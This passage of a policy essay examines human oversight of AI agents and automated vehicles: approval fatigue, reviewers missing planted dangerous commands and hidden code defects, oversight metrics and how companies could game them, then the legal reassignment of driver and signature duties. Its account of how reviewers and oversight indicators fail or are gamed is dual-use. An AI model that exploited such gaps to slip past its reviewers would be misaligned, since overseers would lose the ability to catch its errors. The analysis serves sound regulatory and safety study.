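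The failures Green describes include both too much trust in algorithms and poor decisions to overrule them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled risk scores, typically to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. Green argues that oversight rules also cause harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and shift the blame to junior staff.

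He proposes that before an agency may use an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works and win public approval. The burden of proof does belong with the agency. But his pessimism may not fully apply to agents, because much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, that a judge cannot check when making the decision. A reviewer can often check right away whether an agent is about to make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder.

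### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Coding agents provide the best data on people who approve an agent's actions one by one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

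Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they review, since most of the commands are harmless and should be approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Separating these explanations requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

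Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused six commands that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

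The result suited Anthropic, which was about to make the classifier the default. The testers also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, and people may check more carefully when they do. But behaviour on real projects isn't very reassuring, since 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

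If reviewers detect 13.6% of errors, checking the sample of 600 has only about a one-in-three chance of catching one. Bringing that chance back to 95% would take about 4,400 checks, which is more than the agent produces in two days.

Tiredness only partly explains why human review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains, so even an alert user would have to open the file to make a sensible decision.

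People also struggle when they review finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a defect that those checks did not catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

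The programmers' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had resolved the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect rather than finding it, so the difference overstates the benefit of reading slowly.

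### Does overseeing agents erode the skill?

Loss of skill is a longer-lasting problem for human review than fatigue, which a night's rest can relieve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can follow, so the overseer relies on shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passed its tests. The agent also does the work that used to keep the overseer in practice. As the overseer's knowledge fades, mistakes become harder to spot. Developers may then train later versions on the overseer's approvals, which rewards output that is easy to approve.

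The core of this argument dates from 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. She called this an "irony of automation".

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper contains no new experiment. They support the claim that attention lapses well, but for the loss of skill they rely heavily on research into other kinds of automation, programmers' own accounts, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this shows that someone who has overseen agents for a year catches fewer errors than before. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and the number of defects fixed, although 36 people are too few to rule one out. A better test would be to plant errors for the same reviewers over a year and compare them with colleagues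 who still do the work by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a long plan. Still, there is some evidence of adaptation. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may account for part of the gain, but the programmers also got feedback that most reviewers never receive, since an undiscovered error can't be reported to the reviewer who missed it.

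The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a similar argument and recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. This seems a sensible precaution in jobs where a person may have to take over, even though a long-term loss of skill from using AI agents remains unproven.

### When a person improves on the machine

A reviewer makes the final results more accurate only by fixing more of the machine's answers than they spoil. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share p of cases, and the reviewer fixes a share d of those errors but spoils a share f of the correct answers. Accuracy then changes by

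pd − (1 − p)f

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in the formula. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw the answers of CORA, an AI system that cites its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

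So AI clearly helped the physicians, but their final answers were less accurate than CORA's own. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. In the formula, p is 12.5%, d is 34% and f is 10%, which gives a loss of about five percentage points. These were exam-style questions, with no patient to examine or talk to, so they left out much of what a doctor could add. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI also improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not automatically beat AI alone.

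The more accurate an agent is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve its results. If an agent is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the reviewer catches 40% of those errors, the reviewer must spoil fewer than about one correct result in 500 for review to reduce the total number of errors. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equal. When a missed error wipes a database and a false alarm takes two minutes to resolve, a reviewer can raise many false alarms and still be worth having.

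People do best when they have information the machine lacks or can test its work. Green mentions one encouraging evaluation, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. The programmers who fixed 39% of hidden defects also improved on the agent, which had left all of them in.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. That percentage is low partly because the model was seldom wrong. It is more useful to compare the model's 120 wrong predictions with the 12 observations that met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

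Several changes to staffing and software look promising:

- Expert reviewers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven and six of them.
- Shorter sessions. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that a reviewer should stop, or change tasks, well before the fiftieth request.
- Reminders that the agent can fail. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the effect seems to fade fast.
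- Fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, against 3% of individual requests. Some of them may simply want a different design, so this shows engagement rather than error detection. In a survey that *Hedwig* (2026) reports, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began their oversight even earlier, while configuring the agent and planning its work.
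- Automatic screening. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that screening by risk was the only approach to promise both few interruptions and high security, but that no product used it. Anthropic made a system of this kind its default in August. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's should also help, because the AI's answer then can't shape their first impression. Chanda and colleagues used this order but had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

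Citations had mixed effects in the same study. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, the physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A rule requiring agents to cite sources may therefore make the agents' mistakes more persuasive, unless someone checks that the sources support the answer.

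### Indicators a regulator could demand

Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring review times, override rates, requests for evidence and whether reviewers catch planted errors. They warn that these records can be used for workplace surveillance, and that the measures stop being reliable once people treat them as targets (Goodhart's law). The table adds a blind second review and lists ways to game each indicator, with possible defences.

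| Indicator | Warning sign | How a company could game it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Near zero, although audits find errors | Set a quota; overturn trivial cases | Check how many overrides were correct |
| Time per case | Too short to read the file; no longer for complex cases | Leave files open; put a timer on the "approve" button | Compare with logs of which documents the reviewer opened |
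| Requests for evidence | No increase when the stakes rise | Tell reviewers to click on links | Use only alongside other indicators |
| Planted errors caught | A low or falling share | Plant obvious errors; warn reviewers | Let outsiders choose errors based on real incidents |
| Blind second review | The second reviewer finds many errors in approved cases | Pick easy cases or a lenient colleague | Let the regulator draw the sample |

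The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but also the one most easily misread. A reviewer who always agrees with the machine looks suspicious under the EU guidelines on Article 22, but Green's evidence suggests that more overrides may mean worse decisions. If ten of an agent's 2,000 daily actions are harmful and the reviewer blocks 3% of all actions, at least 50 of the 60 blocked actions are harmless.

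Time per case is more useful as a warning sign of inadequate review than as a target. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but spending three minutes on a case doesn't prove that the reviewer read the file. Companies can also use this measure to rush reviewers. According to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' group, Cigna's dashboards listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance, and its doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job that quickly. A regulator who asks for average review times should therefore also ask whether managers set speed targets.

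Planting errors gives the most direct estimate of a reviewer's detection rate, but a useful estimate requires a fair number of them. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. Someone who reviews 400 cases a day sees 8,000 in 20 working days, so 40 planted errors would make up 0.5% of the workload. Planting many more would make the estimate more precise, but the reviewer might learn to expect errors and catch a larger share of them than on an ordinary day.

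The planted error must also be harmless if the reviewer misses it. Anthropic changed only the text of the request that its testers saw, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. A hospital cannot safely put a false diagnosis in a real patient's record, so it would have to invent patients, and an experienced doctor may recognise that the records are a test.

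## Reassigning the duties of a driver or pilot

Planting errors to test a reviewer only works while there is a reviewer. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel, yet traffic law still gives its driver several duties, which call for different things:

- Controlling the vehicle takes perception, judgement and a way to steer and brake.
- Holding a licence takes someone who can pass a test. It also gives the state something to take away.
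- Paying a fine takes money, and a fine deters only someone who minds losing it.
- Helping at a crash often takes hands, for example to stop someone's bleeding.
- Obeying a police officer takes the ability to understand a signal that the officer may have just improvised.

One person used to be able to perform all of a driver's duties, so the word "driver" was enough. Software can control a vehicle, but it cannot pay money or do tasks that need hands. Somebody therefore has to decide who takes on each duty, and in particular who becomes the responsible entity, the person or company legally answerable for what an automated system does. Lawmakers and regulators have tried four techniques: interpreting existing terms such as "driver" to include software, deeming somebody to be the operator, creating new legal roles, and moving an individual's duties to an organisation.

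### Reading "driver" to include software

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how a car with no steering wheel or pedals could meet the federal vehicle standards, which define the driver as the occupant behind the steering control. Google suggested that NHTSA could ignore references to a driver, treat the software as the driver, or treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver.

NHTSA (2016) treated the software as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". This was practical, but it stretched the legal definition of a driver a long way, since that definition describes an occupant seated behind the steering controls.

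This interpretation worked best where a standard described an action without saying who performed it. For example, one standard requires the brake to be depressed before the transmission leaves "park". NHTSA agreed that this did not necessarily require a human foot, but it wanted more information and a new test before accepting Google's design.

Treating the software as the driver did not work for every clause. Some clauses name a part of the body. The brakes need a foot control, and the headlamp switch must work by a movement of "the driver's hand or foot". NHTSA concluded that calling the software a driver could not get around such plain wording. Other clauses require warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that the driver was now the software, but it had no way to check what is "visible" to a computer. It suggested that Google apply for exemptions in the meantime.

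NHTSA also explained that it could not go further because an interpretation may clarify a rule but may not change its substance. When a rule's existing wording cannot be read to cover a case, the agency has to amend the rule. The letter applied only to the design Google had described, and NHTSA could revoke it if the facts changed.

Even if the reading had worked everywhere, it would have reassigned very few of a driver's duties. The federal standards bind manufacturers, and the word "driver" in them mostly determines where equipment goes and how it works. If a court read a traffic code the same way, the offender would be a driving system with no money to pay a fine.

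### Deeming somebody to be the operator

A legislature can declare who the operator is instead of stretching an existing definition. Texas did this in 2017. Under its law, when an automated driving system is engaged, the system's owner counts as the operator for judging compliance with traffic law, even if the owner is not in the vehicle. The system counts as licensed.

Holding the owner responsible works well for fines, since an owner can pay them. The licence is more of a fiction, because declaring software licensed doesn't show that anyone has tested it. The 2017 law also left the state with no licence to suspend. Texas filled much of that gap in 2025 by requiring companies to obtain state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially.

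The Texas law works least well after a crash. It requires "the automated motor vehicle or any human operator" to comply with the ordinary accident rules, which include giving injured people reasonable assistance, and an empty car can give little. Florida took a more realistic approach in 2019 and treats the duty as satisfied if the owner, or the car itself, promptly alerts the police. An empty car can obey that rule, but an injured cyclist on a deserted road goes without the first aid a driver might have given.

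Florida also deems the automated driving system itself to be the operator, which again means that the offender has no money to pay a fine. Texas's choice of the owner has a different drawback. A robotaxi company can correct the software it owns, but a family that buys a self-driving car may be held responsible for software that it cannot inspect or change.

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws for US states, tried to solve this problem in its 2019 Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act. The model act creates the role of "automated driving provider", which a company, typically the system's developer or the vehicle's manufacturer, must volunteer to take on. A vehicle may drive itself only if it has a recognised provider, and the provider then counts as its driver under the rules of the road. Deeming someone the driver works much better this way, because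 the duty falls on a company that volunteered for it and can usually fix the fault.

### Creating new roles

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further and splits up the driver's legal position.

- The authorised self-driving entity is a company that, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Every authorised vehicle must have one.
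- The user-in-charge is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it.
- The licensed operator oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi trip or an empty delivery van.

With some exceptions, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from how the vehicle drives itself, but keeps a driver's other liabilities, such as those for insurance. The act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. This provision is useful to copy because it prevents anyone from escaping a duty by leaving the role empty.

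The penalties suit companies. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* lists fines, compliance notices and redress notices. Regulators can also withdraw, vary or suspend a vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle commits any traffic infraction, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*. An authorisation is the nearest thing here to a driving licence, but it can cover every car of the same design. Suspending it over one illegal turn would be like taking away thousands of licences, so regulators will probably rely mostly on the smaller penalties.

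The official *Explanatory Notes* (2024) say that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Nobody can yet judge how well the arrangement works. The main provisions still need detailed regulations, and the government is aiming for 2027, according to a September 2026 summary by Carrilho for the website Net Zero Compare.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane, the car might stop and propose crossing a solid line, and the supervisor would say yes or no. If the car has stopped because of a fault, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take steps to keep traffic safe. The law does not require the supervisor to watch continuously. The vehicle's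 keeper must maintain it and make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer has separate duties, such as assessing the risk of hacking.

The German role covers more of what a human driver used to do, since passengers and the police have a particular person to deal with. But it also gives that person duties, and failing to perform them might later be seen as fault.

### A treaty that required a driver

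Germany and the UK also had to consider the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, to which both are parties and the United States is not. Under Article 8, "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver", and drivers must be able to control their vehicles at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 allowed systems that assist a driver, but vehicles still needed a driver.

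A further amendment, Article 34 bis, took effect on 14 July 2022. It deems the requirement for a driver to be satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical and operating rules, and with any international rules that apply. This holds only within the country whose domestic rules the system meets, so a car that can lawfully drive itself in Germany may need a human driver in a neighbouring country.

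Article 34 bis deems the requirement for a driver satisfied but doesn't reassign the driver's duties. For example, the convention requires a driver involved in an accident to stop and, if someone is hurt, to notify the police. The amendment doesn't give those tasks to anybody else, so national law has to. Deeming a requirement satisfied is quick, and sometimes it is all that a treaty can achieve, but a legislator who copied the clause into a traffic code would leave several duties with nobody responsible for them.

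### From the pilot to the company

Drone law is moving duties from a person to an organisation. Part 107, the FAA's main rule for small commercial drones since 2016, makes a certificated remote pilot responsible for each flight. The pilot may fly only one drone at a time, so a company with 100 drones in the air would need 100 pilots unless it had a waiver. The pilot must also normally be able to see the drone, or have an observer who can. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025) explains that companies wanting to fly further have needed individual waivers or exemptions.

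The FAA proposed replacement rules for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025. According to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), they would cover drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and fly no higher than 400 feet. The company would hold a permit or certificate, and nobody would need a pilot's certificate. The company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for safety, and flight coordinators to monitor the drones and step in when necessary. It would also need the FAA's approval for the area where it flies, and would have to launch from places with controlled access, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

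Reassigning a pilot's duties to the company makes sense for automated flights. A pilot's certificate shows that someone can fly, but the main risks here are poor maintenance, bad software and badly planned routes, all of which the company controls. The company is also easier to inspect than 100 separate pilots.

The duty to give way, however, would partly move to people outside the company. Under Part 107 the drone must give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone, though not near airports or over the most crowded areas. Its pilot may be unable to see a small drone in time to avoid it, and so is badly placed to perform this duty. The pilot could avoid the duty by buying a transmitter. If that is the aim, as it seems to be, the rule should state it directly.

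The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions. Part 108 was still a proposal on 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and that the statutory deadline was 7 December. Until the rule takes effect, companies depend on waivers and exemptions.

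### The duties side by side

The table takes one example of each technique.

| Duty | Reading "driver" to include software (NHTSA letter, 2016) | Deeming an operator (Texas, 2017) | New roles (UK, 2024) | Moving duties to an organisation (proposed Part 108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the vehicle | Software | Software; its owner answers for traffic violations | Software; the self-driving entity answers for it | Software; the company answers for it, and flight coordinators can intervene |
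| Holding a licence | Not covered | The system counts as licensed | Authorisation for the vehicle; licence for the operator of trips without a user-in-charge | Permit or certificate for the company |
| Paying fines | Not covered | Owner of the system | Self-driving entity or licensed operator | Company |
| Helping at a crash | Not covered | The vehicle, or a human operator if there is one | Mostly depends on regulations still to come | The company reports accidents; nobody is on the scene |
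| Obeying a police officer | Not covered | Owner answers for a failure to obey | Separate powers to stop and seize vehicles | Little equivalent in the air |

Duties involving money and paperwork are easy to reassign, and every technique except reinterpretation reassigns them. The duties in the bottom two rows of the table are harder to reassign because they require someone or something to act at a particular place. The duty to put out truck warning devices raises the same problem.

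### A ticket with nobody to give it to

Before 2026, a police officer in California who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn could stop it but had nobody to ticket. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes such cars as having "gotten away with it".

The legislature repaired it with a 2024 law, AB 1777, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the necessary regulations on 28 April 2026. An officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a hearing in June, describes the process:

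1. The officer writes down the alleged violation, the licence plate, the time and the place, and confirms that the car was driving itself.
2. The officer leaves the notice in the car, with the registration and insurance papers.
3. The manufacturer sends it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reported a clear danger of injury.
4. The DMV may ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

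The briefing dates the notices from 1 January 2026, but press reports give 1 July. The later date is more plausible because the statute could not take effect until the DMV issued its regulations.

A notice carries no set penalty. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest the notice. A human driver, by comparison, faces a fine and can eventually lose their licence.

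The missing fine may not matter much. The safety engineer Philip Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that keeping count of violations might be enough to motivate it. He added that what matters is what happens after a notice is issued. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it rarely did. The new rules also let it cut the size of a fleet, limit its hours or keep it off certain roads, so it could respond proportionately to a run of notices.

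But the score has to be accurate, and the system is poorly designed to ensure that. The police need not send the DMV a copy of the notice, and the Assembly briefing found no clear way for them to check that a notice had arrived. The DMV therefore depends on the offender to report its own offence. Officers could fix this at little cost by filing each notice with the DMV electronically when they issue it. California has settled who receives the notice, but the notice has an effect only if the DMV is willing to act on it.

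### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo came to a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, where highway patrol officers had lined up their cars to hold back traffic while somebody cleared debris. The Waymo edged towards an opening between the patrol cars until the officers closed it, as Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

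On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May. Waymo's June recall, which followed 13 cases that NHTSA cited from April and May, had not solved the problem either. After the ban, Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026).

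This time everybody knew Waymo was the responsible company, the DMV used its power to act, and Waymo had strong commercial reasons to comply. The cars still did not reliably do what a driver does. Transferring a driver's liability to a company by statute does not enable its cars to recognise that three patrol cars driving slowly side by side mean "stay behind us".

The duty to obey an officer is difficult for software to meet partly because an officer's instructions can take so many forms. Engineers can program a speed limit in advance, but an officer may wave, shout, point a torch or park across a lane, and the driver must work out what that means. Construction crews also improvise when cones fall over or a closure starts early.

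Waymo points out that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That is a strong argument for letting the cars drive in general, and a city that banned them outright might well see more people hurt. It's a weaker argument for letting them drive through construction zones, because an average over millions of miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation that matters to road workers.

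Authorities could make the duty easier by changing how they give the order. Under the April regulations, local emergency officials can close an area by sending manufacturers an electronic message, and manufacturers must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This suits a building fire much better than a traffic break, which moves along the road and may be over in minutes. Electronic notice of planned road closures should help more, but it would shift work from the car company to road crews, and a crew that forgot to send the notice would still expect cars to respect the cones.

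The DMV has relied on more than messages. Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. For a duty like this, it is better to require demonstrated ability than a promise to pay when things go wrong. The DMV has given no timetable.

### Do remote staff become blamed stand-ins?

Companies assign some of the remaining duties to people in distant offices. California's 2026 rules distinguish a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who sends the car guidance or a new goal when it is stuck. Both need a driving licence and must be able to immobilise the vehicle. Emergency crews must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds.

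One objection is that licensed remote workers will become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they could not prevent. With no driver to hold responsible, prosecutors and journalists would find it easy to blame them instead.

A remote driver with a good video link may pass Crootof and colleagues' test of power, information, judgement and time, at least at low speed, but a remote assistant often won't. At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, which gives the assistant little time to look at an unfamiliar scene and answer a question. The assistant also depends on the car to request help, which it is unlikely to do if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

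Remote assistants can also be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. If each stop had needed two minutes of an assistant's attention, that would have been 53 hours of work arriving at nearly the same time. It would have been unreasonable to blame whichever assistant was handling a car that blocked a fire engine, because the company decided how many assistants to employ.

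In the most prominent failure so far, though, the consequences fell on the company, contrary to what the objection predicts. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. California revoked Cruise's permit amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi service. This is only one case, and the alleged cover-up made management easier to blame, so it doesn't show that a remote worker would be safe after a more ordinary accident.

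The objection is strongest where a law gives duties to a named individual. Germany's technical supervisor is the clearest example, since a prosecutor could ask whether approving a particular manoeuvre was negligent. Under German law, the vehicle's keeper is strictly liable (without proof of fault) for most injuries, and compulsory insurance covers the supervisor, so victims have little need to sue the supervisor. The supervisor could still face a criminal charge. Part 108's operations supervisor could be similarly exposed if the FAA keeps the role in the final rule.

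The UK's user-in-charge resembles the airline pilot in Elish's account even more closely. This person loses immunity for how the car drives if it asks them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. But the act also requires the request to give them enough time, and the car must be able to deal safely with someone who does not respond, a backup that a pilot lacks when the autopilot disconnects.

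Companies should still use remote staff, because passengers, police and injured people all benefit from having someone to talk to. A legislature can require this human contact but put the legal duty on the company and hold the worker liable only for their own serious misconduct. It should also regulate remote workers' conditions. California limits remote drivers of heavy trucks to 11 hours of driving in a 14-hour shift but, according to the Assembly briefing, sets no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles. A robotaxi company could therefore put an exhausted licence holder in charge of a car full of passengers.

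## Replacing a human signature or certification

Software can put a name at the bottom of a document in a fraction of a second. But people ask for signatures for up to three reasons, and software serves some of them better than others:

- Identity: the signature shows whom the document binds.
- Intention: it shows that this person meant to accept what the document says.
- Checking: it vouches that somebody examined the contents.

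The 1996 *Guide to Enactment of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce*, which advises countries on giving electronic documents legal force, has a similar list of a signature's functions and adds that they depend on the document. A signature for a parcel does little more than identify the recipient, while an engineer's signature on a building plan is valuable mainly because the engineer has checked the plan.

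A signature can show who is signing, that they intend to be bound, and that someone has checked the document. A company can settle the first two in advance by agreeing that its AI purchasing agent's orders will bind it. Automated signing often can't show the third, because an advance agreement is not evidence that a check took place.

### Contracts that nobody has read

Contract law was fairly easy to automate because it had never required people to check the terms they signed. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print on an order form for a cigarette machine, although she had signed it without reading it.

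The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, goes further. It is a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes. Its section 14, which appears in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, has three rules:

1. Two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms.
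2. An electronic agent and a person can form a contract, for example when a shopper clicks "buy" knowing that the click will complete the sale.
3. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

An electronic agent is any program that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing each step, such as the checkout on a shopping website. If a hotel's stock program orders 400 towels from a supplier's sales program overnight, the contract isn't invalid just because no one at the hotel reviewed the order. UETA's official comments explain that the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They also note that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave it to courts to adapt the definition if that happens.

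UETA does not cover wills. This makes sense because the formalities of a will are partly meant to make the testator stop and think.

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems whose output is not predetermined. As UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the law, the main provisions work as follows:

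- Article 5 stops a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it or intervened.
- Article 7 attributes a system's action according to whatever procedure the parties agreed. If they agreed none, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.
- Article 10 stops a party from excusing a breach of the law solely by pointing out that it used an automated system.

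The word "solely" limits Article 5, so a country can enact the model law and still require a human signature on a mortgage, and two companies can agree that only a named manager may approve orders above a certain value.

UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine what a party knew or intended when its system acted alone, but left the question to judges.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

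Judges in Singapore had already faced that question. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program had supplied most of the orders on Quoine's market, so few orders remained. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, whenever there were too few orders to work from.

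Quoine's system then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. A party can sometimes escape a contract if it was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal looked instead at what B2C2's programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he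 meant to exploit that.

The majority found that he did not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how reliably the exchange worked, rather than about the terms of the trades. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its own agreement by cancelling them.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's programmer had answered that question the morning after the trades, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

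The majority's test gives more certainty, which matters when a program may resell what it bought within seconds. But it favours a programmer who never considers why anyone would pay 250 times the market price. Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 had not resold the bitcoin and nobody else would have lost anything if the trade were undone. He accepted that a court should refuse to undo a trade once an innocent buyer had acquired rights.

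### Agents that choose their own terms

The majority relied heavily on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A person had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, so the judges could ask him why. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

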